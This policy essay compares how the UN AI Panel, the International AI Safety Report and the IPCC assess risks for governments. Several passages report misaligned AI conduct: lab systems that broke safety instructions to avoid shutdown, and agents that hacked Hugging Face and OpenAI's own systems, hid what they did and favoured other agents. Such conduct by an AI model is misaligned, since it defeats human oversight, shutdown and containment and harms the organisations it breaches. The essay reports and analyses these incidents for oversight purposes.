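The harms in the report range from documented to hypothetical. An estimated 1.2 million children in 11 countries of the global South have had their images turned into sexual deepfakes. Court cases allege that chatbots contributed to suicides by reinforcing vulnerable users' existing beliefs. The Panel also warns that no reliable method exists for keeping control of highly autonomous AI systems, and that some systems in laboratory tests have violated safety instructions in order to avoid being shut down.

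#### How fast is "every four to seven months"?

The doubling time the Panel cites for software tasks is based on a measure from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. METR measures a task's difficulty by how long a human expert would need to complete it. Its usual figure is the length of task at which a system succeeds half the time, so it is little help in judging whether an office could leave the system unsupervised.

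If something doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2 to the power of 12/*d* in a year. For the two ends of the Panel's range this gives:

- doubling every seven months: 2^(12/7) ≈ 3.3 times in a year
- doubling every four months: 2^(12/4) = 8 times in a year

The gap widens quickly. If a system can do tasks that take a person one hour, then two years later the slower rate would bring it to tasks of about 11 hours, and the faster rate to tasks of 64 hours, or eight working days. A ministry planning its staffing would want to know which rate is closer to the truth.

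A chart in the full report partly answers this by showing a doubling time of 6.6 months over the longer period and 4.6 months since October 2024. The range in the executive summary therefore seems to combine figures for two periods rather than give a margin of error. If the recent rate holds, tasks grow about sixfold in a year and the slower figure is already out of date. One sentence explaining this would have been more useful to governments than the range.

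#### What the Panel says about its own uncertainty

The report has no equivalent of the IPCC's two scales. It says, for instance, that the gap between AI's capabilities and methods for managing risk "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". Readers cannot tell whether "may" means a chance of one in a hundred or one in three, or how many of the authors would have accepted either number. The authors may have had no defensible number to give, but the IPCC's confidence scale is meant for that situation, and a rating such as "limited evidence, low agreement" would have given governments more information than "may".

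The chapter on economics is better at showing that economists disagree, because it gives their forecasts side by side. One forecast is that AI will add less than 1% to productivity over ten years, and another is that national income will be 5–7% higher over the same period. The chapter also includes a scenario of full automation in which output rises tenfold while real wages fall sharply.

The treatment of jobs is weaker. Relative employment has fallen by roughly 15% among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, while Danish data show almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. The authors take the contrast as evidence that the same technology has different effects under different institutions. They may be right, but the American figure covers only young workers and the two studies used different methods. Either difference could produce a gap even if the countries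 were identical.

The Panel also lists areas in which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions:

- whether productivity gains on single tasks will add up to gains for a whole economy
- what will happen to employment, and whether new jobs will be good ones or open to many people
- how far AI helps people outside governments to make chemical or biological weapons, and under what conditions this could lead to a deliberate pandemic
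- how much energy, water and minerals AI uses over its full life cycle, since no standard way of measuring this exists
- what effects the global supply chain has, from mines to discarded hardware
- whether the existing instruments for governing AI work
- how individual use of AI adds up to effects on culture, civic life and public trust

This is one of the most useful parts of the report, because a government can treat it as a list of research to fund. The gap on governance will disappoint many readers. The Panel counted more than 40 types of instrument, from binding laws to company codes of ethics, but found little evidence on which of them have real effects, so it can tell ministers little about what has worked elsewhere.

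### The International AI Safety Report and its updates

The International AI Safety Report has a larger team than the UN AI Panel. Bommasani, a computer scientist at Stanford University, counts 96 experts behind the 2025 edition. More than 100 contributed to the 2026 edition, which came out in February. A core group of writers drafts the text, and specialists contribute to particular sections. Outside reviewers and the advisory panel comment on drafts, and the writers decide what to do with the comments.

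The writers also accept sources that no journal has reviewed. This is hard to avoid in AI, where much of the important work first appears as an online manuscript or a company's technical report. Bommasani explains that they judge a source by its originality and impact, and by how openly its authors describe their methods, earlier work, limitations and opposing views. This keeps the report current, but it relies more on the writers' judgement than citing only reviewed papers would.

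An annual edition can still be out of date when it is published. Work on the 2025 edition stopped on 5 December 2024. Two weeks later OpenAI announced test results for a new model, o3, which did far better than its predecessors on some difficult problems in mathematics, programming and abstract reasoning. Bengio added a note at the front to tell readers that progress might be faster than the rest of the report suggested.

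Since then the team has published shorter "key updates" between editions. The first, in October 2025, covered new capabilities and what they meant for risk, and the second, in November, covered technical safeguards. A government could therefore read about the year's advances in capability almost four months before the full 2026 edition. The updates are quicker because they cover far fewer topics, so an official who needs to know about AI and employment, for example, still has to wait for the annual report.

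### The September brief as a test of fast advice

The UN AI Panel's equivalent is the thematic brief. The first covered the break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Between May and July 2026, OpenAI's agents also compromised parts of OpenAI's own systems, without a human directing the individual steps.

The Panel released its brief quickly. Hugging Face disclosed the incident on 16 July and OpenAI publicly took responsibility on 21 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), which covered OpenAI's technical report on 26 August. The brief came out on 21 September, 67 days after the first disclosure and 26 days after the Fortune article. The timing was also good because world leaders were then gathering in New York for the General Assembly.

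The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* summarises its members' conclusions. They called the incident one of the clearest real-world warnings so far of one way people could lose control of AI, in which capable agents pursue goals that conflict with what people want. Greater capability can help such agents find loopholes and hide what they have done. The members did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when it might happen, but they pointed out that stopping this incident does not show that people will be able to control more capable agents. They also noted that no single company or country sees enough incidents to recognise every pattern. They described how aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity manage comparable dangers, but did not recommend a policy.

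The members drew on the two companies' disclosures, wider research and an independent investigation by METR, so they did not depend entirely on OpenAI's account of its own failure. The brief itself received only light review. The Panel published it as an "advance unedited version", with corrected versions to follow at the same address. Neither its web page nor its press release mentions outside scientific review.

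The press release is also more dramatic than the summary. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". That is a large claim to rest mainly on one incident, even with other research behind it. The same document also gives a more ordinary explanation, that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices, and calls this the immediate lesson.

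Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, think the main explanation should have been the ordinary one, that a company gave agents a fixed goal and weak limits and the agents did what one would expect. In their view, treating this as a fault in the model moves the blame away from the people who built and deployed it. They also object to the brief's language. The panel's members explain that words such as "goal" and "cheat" are shorthand for observable behaviour, but later write that agents "willingly" accepted a loss to benefit other agents.

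The objection to language is fair. The reasons a model writes down may not be what produced its behaviour, as the Panel warned in its own July report. But the break-in happened regardless of how anyone interprets the agents' notes. The two explanations are compatible, since poor containment explains how the agents got out and their training may explain why they tried. A government that accepted only the first would look to liability law and security standards, while one that accepted only the second would pay for research on training. A government probably needs both explanations, and a brief with a few weeks of outside review might have given them more equal space.

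The brief did reasonably well for a first attempt. It gave governments an independent account within about ten weeks, while the subject was still on their agenda. They should treat it as a well-informed early assessment and read the later versions before basing a law on it.

### Does the Panel's definition of AI hide the people who make it?

Salvaggio (2026) had already made a similar complaint about the July report in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, which compared the Panel's definition of AI with earlier ones. The OECD's 2019 definition referred to "human-defined objectives" and to systems that people design to operate with some autonomy. The OECD removed both references in 2023, and the EU's AI Act of 2024 restored the reference to design. The Panel removed it again, dropped objectives altogether, and described AI as machine systems that "perceive, learn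 and act".

Salvaggio argues that this wording is a political choice presented as neutral. Saying that a system simply learns from experience makes harm seem to come from the system and leaves out the company that chose its data and purpose. Others tend to adopt the UN's wording, so national policies could repeat the omission.

The rest of the report offers a partial answer. It states that most notable models come from private companies, and that decisions about training data, safeguards and release "sit inside private firms". It also calls AI persuasion "engineered, not inevitable". Salvaggio quotes another passage, which attributes harm mainly to decisions about design and deployment, and concludes that the definition undermines it. The September brief more explicitly attributes the agents' behaviour to "deliberate corporate choices about training, evaluation and deployment".

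There is also a practical reason to leave "human-defined" out of a definition. Modern systems pick up some of their objectives from data, and if a law covered only objectives set by humans, a developer might argue that it had not set the harmful one. This does not explain why the Panel left out design, since including it would have taken only three or four words. Salvaggio is right about the wording, but there is little evidence that it has misled anyone. Officials who borrow a definition for a law would do better to start from the EU's, which lawyers wrote for that purpose.

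### Do scientific panels understate risk?

Salvaggio, and Tucker and colleagues, suspect the Panel of making AI sound too powerful. By contrast, in a study of climate assessments, *Climate change prediction*, Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013) compared past projections with what later happened and found that scientists had underestimated the effects of warming more often than they had overestimated them. They called this "erring on the side of least drama" and argued that because scientists value restraint and scepticism, they require stronger proof for dramatic claims than for mild ones.

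Sea-level projections show how this can happen without anyone being dishonest. In 2007 the IPCC projected a rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s. It left out any rapid acceleration in ice flow from Greenland and Antarctica because the published research gave no sound basis for a number. The IPCC stated this in the report, but many readers would have taken 59 centimetres as the worst case.

Brysse and colleagues studied only a small number of cases, and they acknowledged that some projections had been too high. The IPCC has also found a way to reduce the problem. In 2021 it again gave a likely range for sea level, but added that a rise approaching two metres by 2100 could not be ruled out if emissions were very high. It marked this as low confidence, so readers learn about both the possibility and the weakness of the evidence.

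It is unclear whether AI panels have the same habit. Experts have been too cautious in predicting some capabilities. The UN AI Panel notes that AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad much earlier than many experts had predicted. But underestimating what a system can do is different from underestimating the harm it will cause, and the Panel's leaders do not sound restrained about the latter. When the report came out, Ressa said in the Panel's press release that the risks to societies, to security and "to our species" were too high (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026).

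If every author must accept every sentence, the most cautious author can weaken any of them. The UN AI Panel's looser consensus rule gives a cautious minority less power to do this, but a strong sentence can also pass over objections that the reader never sees. Stating low-confidence, high-impact possibilities separately, as the IPCC does for sea level, would help with both problems.

### Could a conference find out what researchers agree on?

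Bommasani proposes a different source of consensus, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), the largest annual meeting of AI researchers. He distinguishes between producing evidence, collecting it, and establishing what scientists agree on. Researchers already produce evidence, and he considers the International AI Safety Report the best example of collecting it. Writing in 2025, he thought nobody was establishing what scientists agree on for AI policy. He also thought the Safety Report's team should not take on this job, since the report already takes months and more than a hundred people to produce.

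NeurIPS has obvious advantages. It drew more than 16,000 people in person in 2024, from many countries and most branches of the field, and it already runs a large online system for reviewing papers. Bommasani contrasts it with the international AI summits, where priorities change with the politicians. At the 2023 summit, the American vice president, Kamala Harris, spoke about the full range of AI risks. Her successor, J.D. Vance, told the 2025 summit that he had come to talk about opportunity instead of safety. Bommasani suggests starting with small pilots modelled on the IPCC, and he expects researchers to keep disagreeing on many points.

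The objection he takes most seriously is that the AI industry pays for much of the conference, sends many of its participants and has people in its leadership. He believes NeurIPS can manage this as it manages conflicts of interest among paper reviewers. That seems optimistic, because a reviewer with a conflict can hand one paper to someone else, whereas a large part of the field has a stake in how governments regulate AI. The participants are also mostly technical researchers, so their agreement would carry weight on whether a safety test works, but much less on how AI will affect wages or how a ministry should supervise AI.

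Bommasani wrote before the UN AI Panel existed in its present form, and he left it out because its function was unclear. He also warned that consensus can fragment when several bodies seek it in parallel, which now counts against giving NeurIPS the leading role. But the NeurIPS organisers could ask several thousand researchers whether they accept each of the Panel's main findings and publish how many do. This would show governments how broad the "broad consensus" is, which the Panel cannot do with 40 members.

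## What changes when governments must approve the text

Unlike the members of the UN AI Panel, IPCC authors cannot approve their own summary for policymakers, the short version of the report that most readers see. Government delegates meet to go through it sentence by sentence, and all of them must agree before the IPCC can publish it.

### Line-by-line approval

The IPCC (2013) has three levels of endorsement. Governments "approve" a summary for policymakers by discussing and agreeing on every line. They "adopt" the longer text of a synthesis report section by section. They "accept" the full report without discussing individual lines, and so agree only that it is comprehensive, objective and balanced. Its cover must state that governments have not approved it in detail.

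The scientists who co-chair the working group are responsible for the draft summary. Governments send written comments, the authors revise the draft, and delegates and authors then meet for about a week. Any member government may object to a sentence or propose different wording. The authors explain what the research shows and suggest changes that might satisfy the objector. Difficult passages go to a smaller "contact group". The meeting decides by consensus, so "any diplomat can veto any sentence", as Charles Kolstad, a Stanford economist and IPCC author, said in Howard's *Data Deleted From UN Climate Report Highlight Controversies* (2014).

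The authors' main protection is that the summary must agree with the chapters behind it. A delegate can insist on removing a finding but cannot add one that the chapters do not support. Christopher Field, who co-chaired the working group on climate impacts, compared the arrangement to a pair of valves, with scientists able to move findings into or out of the summary and governments able only to move them out (Associated Press, *UN climate report balances science and politics*, 2014).

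Governments have slightly more influence than this suggests, because they can ask for material that the chapters already contain. *Summary report, 7–12 April 2014* (2014), from Earth Negotiations Bulletin, a service that reports on environmental talks, gives examples from the session on ways to limit greenhouse gas emissions. Norway and Saint Lucia persuaded the meeting to restore median estimates of future warming, and China persuaded it to delete a warning that even higher temperatures were possible.

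Authors can also refuse to be associated with the result. Some did so during the 1995 assessment, after changes to a passage on how economists value human life in different countries.

The consistency rule also works in the other direction. Once governments have approved the summary, the authors may adjust the chapters to match it, and they must list those changes in writing. The rule covers only changes that keep the two texts consistent, which limits how far diplomats can edit the science. Findings that governments delete from a summary can stay in the chapters, as they did in 2014.

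### What governments gain, and how long it takes

The usual argument for approval is that it gives governments a stake in the findings. De Pryck writes in *Governmental Approval* that it makes them active participants in the assessment and creates "ownership" of its content. According to *The Politics of Approval*, sentences from the summary later appear in ministers' speeches, press coverage and official reports. A government that wants to dismiss one of those sentences has to explain why its own delegates agreed to it.

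In 2013 China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil opposed including the "carbon budget" in the summary on physical science. Warming rises almost in proportion to all the carbon dioxide that people have ever emitted, so any temperature limit implies a fixed total of emissions. *Changing climate change* reports that the chapter's authors had expected trouble because of review comments and rumours, and had taken particular care over the support for each sentence. The passage was reportedly the last that delegates approved, and the governments that had opposed it were among those that agreed to it.

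This ownership may not extend far beyond the officials who attend. The British government helps approve IPCC summaries, yet *Publics and UK parliamentarians underestimate the urgency* found that members of the UK parliament underestimated how soon global emissions had to peak, which is one of the summaries' main messages.

Approval is also slow. The meeting on the sixth assessment's synthesis report finished 49 hours late, which led to complaints about a lack of inclusivity, according to IISD, the research institute that publishes the Bulletin. Long overruns are probably hardest on small delegations, which cannot work in shifts or easily change their flights.

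### Berlin, April 2014

The loss of content was clearest at the 2014 session on mitigation in Berlin. More than 605 people attended, including delegates from 107 governments, so the text that "all governments" approved was put to little more than half of the IPCC's 195 members.

Charts in the draft summary showed how emissions had grown in four groups of countries, sorted by World Bank income category. Emissions from industrialised countries had begun to level off, while those from upper-middle-income countries were growing rapidly, as Pidcock (2014) explains in *IPCC authors discuss how science meets politics*. Governments were due to agree a new climate treaty in Paris the following year, and some expected others to use the charts against them. Brazil, China, Malaysia and Saudi Arabia were among those that objected, according to David Victor, one of the report's lead authors.

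The objectors had scientific arguments as well as political ones. They argued that a country's income in a single year is a poor guide to its past emissions, and that other measures, such as human development, also mattered. The authors replied that income was the most important factor they had assessed, and that using four groups kept similar countries together. Dividing the world into developed and developing countries would have hidden the poorest countries, whose emissions remain low.

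A contact group argued about this for three days. On the last day the authors offered to remove the word "income" from everything except a footnote on method, while keeping roughly the same groups. Several countries refused. Ottmar Edenhofer, the German economist who co-chaired the working group, then told the full meeting that there was no consensus and proposed deleting the charts. Delegates could not agree on replacement text either, so they deleted the related paragraphs too. China, India, Saudi Arabia and others objected even to references to where the material appeared in the full report, and delegates dropped two of them.

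Some of the deletions may not have served the governments that objected. The deleted text also covered emissions counted by where people consume goods rather than where factories make them, a method that usually attributes fewer emissions to large exporters such as China.

The approved summary still names economic and population growth as the main drivers of carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels, but it no longer includes the breakdown by groups of countries. The Bulletin's closing analysis therefore slightly overstated the loss when it called the finding that income drives emissions the clearest casualty of the week.

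Governments also shortened a section on international cooperation. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who helped lead the work on it, wrote afterwards that they had removed almost 75% of the text in a two-hour contact group because each deleted passage made at least one of them uncomfortable.

### How the authors explained it

In July 2014 the journal *Science* published three articles in which people who had worked on the report disagreed about what had gone wrong.

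Victor, Reyer Gerlagh and Giovanni Baiocchi focused on the lost information, arguing that a few countries had blocked findings that many scientists had spent years checking. Victor told Howard that he would like to separate diplomats from scientists more firmly but could not imagine governments agreeing. He suggested that the public look to national climate assessments for the most contentious subjects.

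Navroz Dubash, Marc Fleurbaey and Sivan Kartha defended government approval. According to the Stockholm Environment Institute's *Political implications of data presentation*, they argued that it distinguishes the IPCC from the many technical reports, and that shielding authors from governments would probably make the summary less relevant to policy. They wanted scientists and officials to talk earlier and more often. Victor thought this too optimistic, since the report had attracted 38,000 review comments and almost none gave any sign of the fight over country groups.

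Edenhofer and Jan Minx did not think procedure was the main problem. In the Potsdam Institute's *IPCC Co-Chair calls for re-thinking of policy assessments* (2014), Edenhofer rejected the charge that policymakers had written the summary, saying the remaining text was still firmly based on the research. He and Minx compared scientists to mapmakers, who show the possible routes, and policymakers to navigators, who choose one. They thought future reports should openly present policy options under different values and examine how past policies had worked.

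The comparison with maps is useful but does not settle a dispute like the one in Berlin, where the different ways of grouping countries were all accurate but suggested different answers about who should pay. Earlier discussion seems more promising than Victor allowed, since the carbon-budget authors heard about the opposition in advance and could prepare for it. But this works only if governments reveal their objections early, and a government that expects to win at the final meeting has little reason to do so.

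### What comparisons of drafts show

The Berlin summary had unusually many deletions relative to additions. In *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries*, Mach, Freeman and colleagues (2016) compared the drafts that governments received with the final versions of all eight summaries from the fourth and fifth assessments. Every summary grew, by between 17% and 53%. In six of them, the writers deleted fewer than 20 words for every 100 they added. They deleted 33 for every 100 added in the Berlin summary and 47 in the 2007 summary on impacts.

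The treatment of sensitive subjects in the fifth assessment varied a good deal:

| Subject | Words in the draft for governments | Words in the approved summary | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed rise in temperature | 132 | 217 | +64% |
| Apparent pause in warming | 54 | 128 | +137% |
| Cumulative emissions (the carbon budget) | 145 | 275 | +90% |
| Global economic impacts | 113 | 259 | +129% |
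| International cooperation on mitigation | 677 | 233 | −66% |
| Box on the climate convention's objective, in the synthesis report | 156 | 0 | −100% |

The count for international cooperation broadly supports Stavins, whose slightly higher figure may refer to a different draft. Governments seem to have responded to most scientific findings they found awkward by asking for more explanation. They cut most heavily where the text came closest to issues they were negotiating with each other.

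For the 2014 summary on impacts, Mach and colleagues also classified all 886 revisions by purpose. About two-thirds came before the meeting, in response to written comments, and were mostly meant to make the text clearer and more rigorous. Revisions at the meeting more often concerned policy relevance and the range of examples. Field, one of the researchers, had co-chaired the group that wrote this summary, so the researchers were partly judging their own work. Word counts are also a limited measure, because a summary can become longer and blunter at the same time.

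In *The Global Politics of Scientific Consensus*, Hai (2025) looked at which governments supported or opposed the authors' wording during approval of the fifth and sixth assessments. The main division was between countries that industrialised early, such as the United States and Britain, and those that did so later, such as China and India, rather than between large polluters and the countries most vulnerable to climate change. This division reflected their dispute over who should cut emissions, and it was weaker where the science was uncertain. Hai argues that large polluters can then agree to stress the uncertainty, which suits all of them, but describes the evidence for this as only suggestive.

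Deletions can have consequences years later. During the sixth assessment, Saudi Arabia and India wanted to remove a reference to phasing out fossil fuels, and China proposed weaker wording. The approved summary on mitigation uses "phase-out" only once, in reference to facilities with high emissions. In December 2023, the United Arab Emirates, which presided over that year's climate conference, said there was "no science" behind demands for a phase-out to keep warming below 1.5°C. Hai argues that the wording of the summary helped make that claim possible.

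### Stalled timetables and departing members

IPCC governments also decide by consensus when the reports will appear, and they have struggled to agree on a schedule for the seventh assessment. The main question is whether the reports should be ready for 2028, when governments will review progress under the Paris Agreement. At a session in late 2025 they again failed to agree and approved only a measure that let work continue in 2026, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025). Both sides said they wanted to include more authors and officials from developing countries. Some governments think a slower schedule would achieve this, but a report that misses the 2028 review would be less useful to every government taking part.

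In an article published by Aberystwyth University (2024), a researcher who has studied the IPCC for 15 years attributes the dispute to the organisation's success. The researcher argues that the more effectively the IPCC spreads knowledge about the climate, the more deeply it becomes involved in climate politics.

A government can also leave the body. American officials missed the IPCC's session in Hangzhou in February 2025. In a January 2026 memorandum, President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from the IPCC, the biodiversity panel IPBES and dozens of other international bodies. Earlier American delegations had joined the consensus on IPCC summaries, so one administration's approval evidently does little to bind the next.

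IPBES works in much the same way as the IPCC. According to its assessment guide, delegates usually go through a summary line by line in a contact group, and the plenary then approves it with the co-chairs and some of the experts present. Lead authors remain responsible for the chapters and edit them afterwards to reflect changes in the summary.

Governments still use this model for new panels. In June 2025, at a meeting in Punta del Este, Uruguay, they agreed to create a panel on chemicals, waste and pollution and again put a plenary of governments in charge. Two months later, the UN General Assembly created the UN AI Panel without such a plenary.

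### Should governments approve the UN AI Panel's text?

The simplest reason to leave things as they are is speed. Unless governments agree to an exception, IPCC rules require at least six weeks for the first expert review, eight for the second review by experts and governments, and eight for governments' final comments on the summary. These reviews alone take at least 22 weeks, or 154 days, not counting writing, revision or the approval meeting. The UN AI Panel produced its whole first report in 120 days.

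The other reason is candour. If governments had to agree on every line, the United States or China could remove the Panel's statement about how far their companies dominate general-purpose AI, or a chart that sorted countries by their AI capabilities. If Hai's explanation also holds for AI, the two governments might cooperate on some of the cuts. Much of the evidence on severe AI risks is uncertain, and both could find it convenient to stress that uncertainty.

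Some specialists in AI risk expect this kind of pressure. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop where 22 experts discussed how to estimate the harm that advanced AI could do. Participants liked the idea of a body that would combine many independent risk models, as the IPCC does for climate, but thought that the need for consensus had exposed the IPCC to pressure from governments that preferred cautious estimates of risk. An AI equivalent would face similar pressure, because developers have strong commercial and geopolitical reasons to play down the risks of their systems.

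This is informed opinion about a body that does not exist, and it may blame governments too much. Brysse and colleagues attributed the IPCC's underestimates to scientists' own restraint, which would remain even if governments did not approve the text. Companies can also put pressure on a panel that has no plenary, through its members, its donors and the evidence the companies choose to publish. But a plenary would give them another route, because they could ask a friendly government to object to a sentence.

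The case for approval begins with the UN AI Panel's report, because no government has agreed to any of its text. A minister can welcome the report at the Global Dialogue and ignore it at home without contradicting anything their own officials have accepted. Oweke warns in an article for the Council on Foreign Relations that complete isolation from governments can make scientific findings irrelevant to policymakers. Jackson and colleagues similarly warn that a small specialist body may struggle to win trust or obtain the information it needs.

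Delegates can also learn from approval meetings, because they spend a week questioning the people who wrote the assessment. This would be especially valuable for governments with few AI specialists, but many of those governments would also find it hardest to send anyone for a week.

On present evidence, full line-by-line approval looks like a poor choice for an annual report on AI. It would take too long, and two governments with a large stake in the findings could veto any of them. The argument that approval gives governments ownership of the findings is also weaker now that the United States has withdrawn from the IPCC.

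Governments could comment on a text without being able to block it. The IPCC already does this for its technical papers, which draw on its existing reports. Experts and governments have at least four weeks to comment on a draft, and governments have another four to comment on the revised version. The authors then finish the paper with the IPCC's bureau, which acts as an editorial board and can record remaining disagreements in a footnote. Governments do not approve the final paper. A similar process would add about two months of review to the UN AI Panel's work, and a government that disputed a finding would have to do so in public.

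### Evidence that would settle the question

Researchers could test the value of approval with the IPCC's records. The findings that governments deleted from the summary in Berlin are still in the full report, so researchers could compare how often officials later cited them with how often they cited the findings that stayed in the summary. If approval matters, the approved findings should be cited more often, especially in documents from governments that had resisted them. The comparison would be imperfect because the deleted findings were the most controversial, and officials might have avoided them anyway.

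A second test is whether the 107 governments that went to Berlin used the summary more than those that stayed away, as they should have if taking part creates a sense of ownership. A researcher would have to control for wealth and expertise, because governments with larger climate ministries are more likely both to attend and to use the summary.

For AI, the best evidence on whether governments should approve the text will be how they react to findings they dislike. If they accept the Panel's facts and argue about what to do, the Panel hardly needs their approval, but the case for involving them becomes stronger if they routinely dismiss well-supported facts as the opinion of 40 people. The Panel could also run a small trial by writing the summary of one thematic brief, asking willing governments to approve it line by line, and publishing both versions. Readers could then see what the governments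 changed, and researchers could track which version officials used.

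## Where governments meet to coordinate on AI

Governments did not approve the UN AI Panel's first report before publication, so they first responded to it jointly at the Global Dialogue in Geneva. The Dialogue is one of several forums where governments discuss AI. The forums differ mainly in how much a government commits to by taking part.

### From sharing information to binding rules

Governments that want to deal with AI incidents, such as agents breaking into a company's computers, can at least tell each other when one happens. They also need a common definition to count incidents, and common standards for testing models in advance to prevent them. They can go further and make a non-binding promise to require companies to report incidents. A treaty would make that promise legally binding.

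Differing definitions cause problems even within one country. According to Tanner and colleagues, California and New York have coordinated on what counts as an AI incident because reports based on different methods would be hard to compare.

Governments need experts most for definitions and standards. Diplomats can exchange information or sign a pledge with little technical help, but they need experts to write a test that shows whether a model is hiding its abilities.

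| Forum | Who takes part | How far it has gone |
|---|---|---|
| Global Dialogue | All UN member states, with companies and other groups | Exchange of information |
| OECD | Mostly rich countries, and others that sign up to its principles | Common definitions and non-binding principles |
| G7 | Seven rich democracies and the EU | Voluntary commitments |
| Council of Europe | European states, and others that choose to join its AI treaty | A treaty that binds countries that ratify it |
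| World AI Cooperation Organization | 38 founding members by November 2026 | Still preparing to operate; plans to harmonise technical standards |
| Manchester Compact | G20 countries, if they accept it | A British proposal |

### What the Global Dialogue is for

The resolution that created the Panel and the Dialogue sets seven themes for the Dialogue. The organisers grouped these into four for the first meeting: AI's opportunities and wider effects, the gap between countries with and without AI capacity, safety, and human rights. Each year's two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, choose the main topics. Governments do not negotiate the co-chairs' summary. The UN says this is deliberate, because it lets every country take part on an equal footing.

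The main argument for such a forum is that most countries had no other. AEI's *Towards Consensus on AI Science and Governance* cites a World Economic Forum count of 118 countries that belonged to no significant international initiative on governing AI. Many of the governments that pushed for the Dialogue therefore value it for its legitimacy, according to CFR's *The World Is Trying to Govern AI. The UN Wants In*. However, the inclusiveness that makes the process legitimate also makes it harder to agree on anything substantial, as the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) points out.

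### Two days in Geneva

The Dialogue met on 6 and 7 July 2026, after consultations that drew 1,532 written submissions. The UN counted delegations from 163 countries, more than 60 ministers, and over 3,000 participants in all. The United States, which had voted against the Panel's appointment in February, sent a White House adviser, who spoke about AI adoption and economic growth.

The Panel's co-chairs presented their report in plenary on the first day. Guterres spoke before them and summarized the findings as three warnings, according to the transcript in the UN's *Setting the Scene*. He said that AI was advancing faster than institutions could adapt, that a handful of companies and countries controlled it, and that machine-made lies were undermining trust. He then made his own proposals, including common safety baselines for the most advanced systems, a child safety pledge for companies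 and a global fund for AI.

The Panel had declined to recommend policies, though a Secretary-General is free to recommend them. But delegates heard the evidence and Guterres's programme on the same morning, and some may have assumed that the scientists supported the programme too.

They also had little time to study the evidence for themselves. The report came out on Wednesday 1 July, and the meeting opened the following Monday. Few ministries could have read it closely, consulted their specialists and rewritten a prepared speech by then.

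The European Union's statement in Geneva, *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), nevertheless described the Panel's work as a factual baseline for policy and called for the Panel's full independence. It also said that only "rigorous, peer-reviewed, independent, internationally validated evidence" is a solid basis for decisions. The preliminary report does not yet meet that standard, since it mentions no outside review.

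Policy specialists who met two weeks later disagreed about how much the session had achieved. According to Tanner and colleagues, some credited the Panel's report with extending the UN's discussion beyond capacity-building to safety and security. Others thought the discussion had stayed abstract. Both views could be right, since a report can put a subject on the agenda without giving governments anything to decide.

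### What the co-chairs' summary records

The co-chairs, Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, published an 18-page summary on 8 September. They saw four areas of "emerging convergence", whose wording appears in the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*:

- AI holds great promise for development, provided that governments weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity, not only access.
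- Gaps in infrastructure, computing power, data, skills and institutions still affect which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI.
- Human rights, and the protection of children in particular, need attention throughout the life of an AI system.
- No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to cooperate.

The UN describes the four points as the co-chairs' own observations, not a negotiated outcome, so governments have not formally agreed to them. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) notes that the co-chairs also acknowledged that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance".

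The co-chairs' point about human rights looks the least secure. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an analysis by three academics on an international law blog, compared governments' statements. The EU, Australia and Uruguay all referred to AI "grounded in international human rights law". The joint statement of the developing countries and China did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom, and Japan and Türkiye did not mention human rights. A government can leave human rights out of a short speech without opposing them, and Japan is hardly hostile to them, but the comparison suggests that the co-chairs found more agreement on this subject than the speeches contained. The academics thought that universal access to AI, along with the ability to govern it, was the one theme on which the Dialogue might produce commitments.

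Safety was one of the meeting's four themes, but none of the four points mentions testing advanced models or keeping control of autonomous systems, and a government could accept all four points without changing any laws.

The more practical results were voluntary. Governments, companies and other groups listed more than 350 commitments and initiatives in an online "Partnerships Hub". More than 20 countries had also nominated centres for a UN-supported network that will share knowledge about building AI capacity.

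### Why governments put capacity before safety

In the written submissions, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first, according to ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026).

At a February meeting of diplomats and experts, which the United Nations Foundation's *Multilateral AI Diplomacy* (2026) summarises, governments stressed that they did not want to choose between innovation and safety. The ranking probably has more to do with what they can act on than with how important they consider safety. By the Panel's figures, the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. Most other governments have no developer of leading models whose training methods they could regulate. But they can train staff, pay for computing time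 and set conditions on the systems they buy.

How much the ranking matters therefore depends on who can use the advice. The US and Chinese governments and a few companies mostly determine whether anyone follows advice on building advanced models more safely, whatever other governments rank first. Advice on using AI safely, however, is relevant everywhere. For example, if the Panel warns that a medical model may do worse in some languages, a health ministry with trained staff can test the model in its own languages before buying it. Ministries without such staff need capacity-building before they can use the advice.

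Funding for AI capacity can help a government check AI systems if it trains regulators and auditors to read safety assessments and act on them. Paying for chips and subscriptions only gives the government more AI. Guterres told the Dialogue that his proposed fund would build "skills, data and affordable computing power", but did not mention regulators or testing. The share of any such fund spent on supervision would be a good measure of whether putting capacity first helps safety advice or displaces it.

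### Common understandings by 2027

Jihoon Cha of South Korea and Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis will co-chair the second Dialogue in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. They have a harder job than López and Tammsaar, because the UN General Assembly (2025) also instructed them to hold consultations in which governments "agree on common understandings on priority areas" for governing AI internationally. The result will go to the review of the Global Digital Compact in September 2027.

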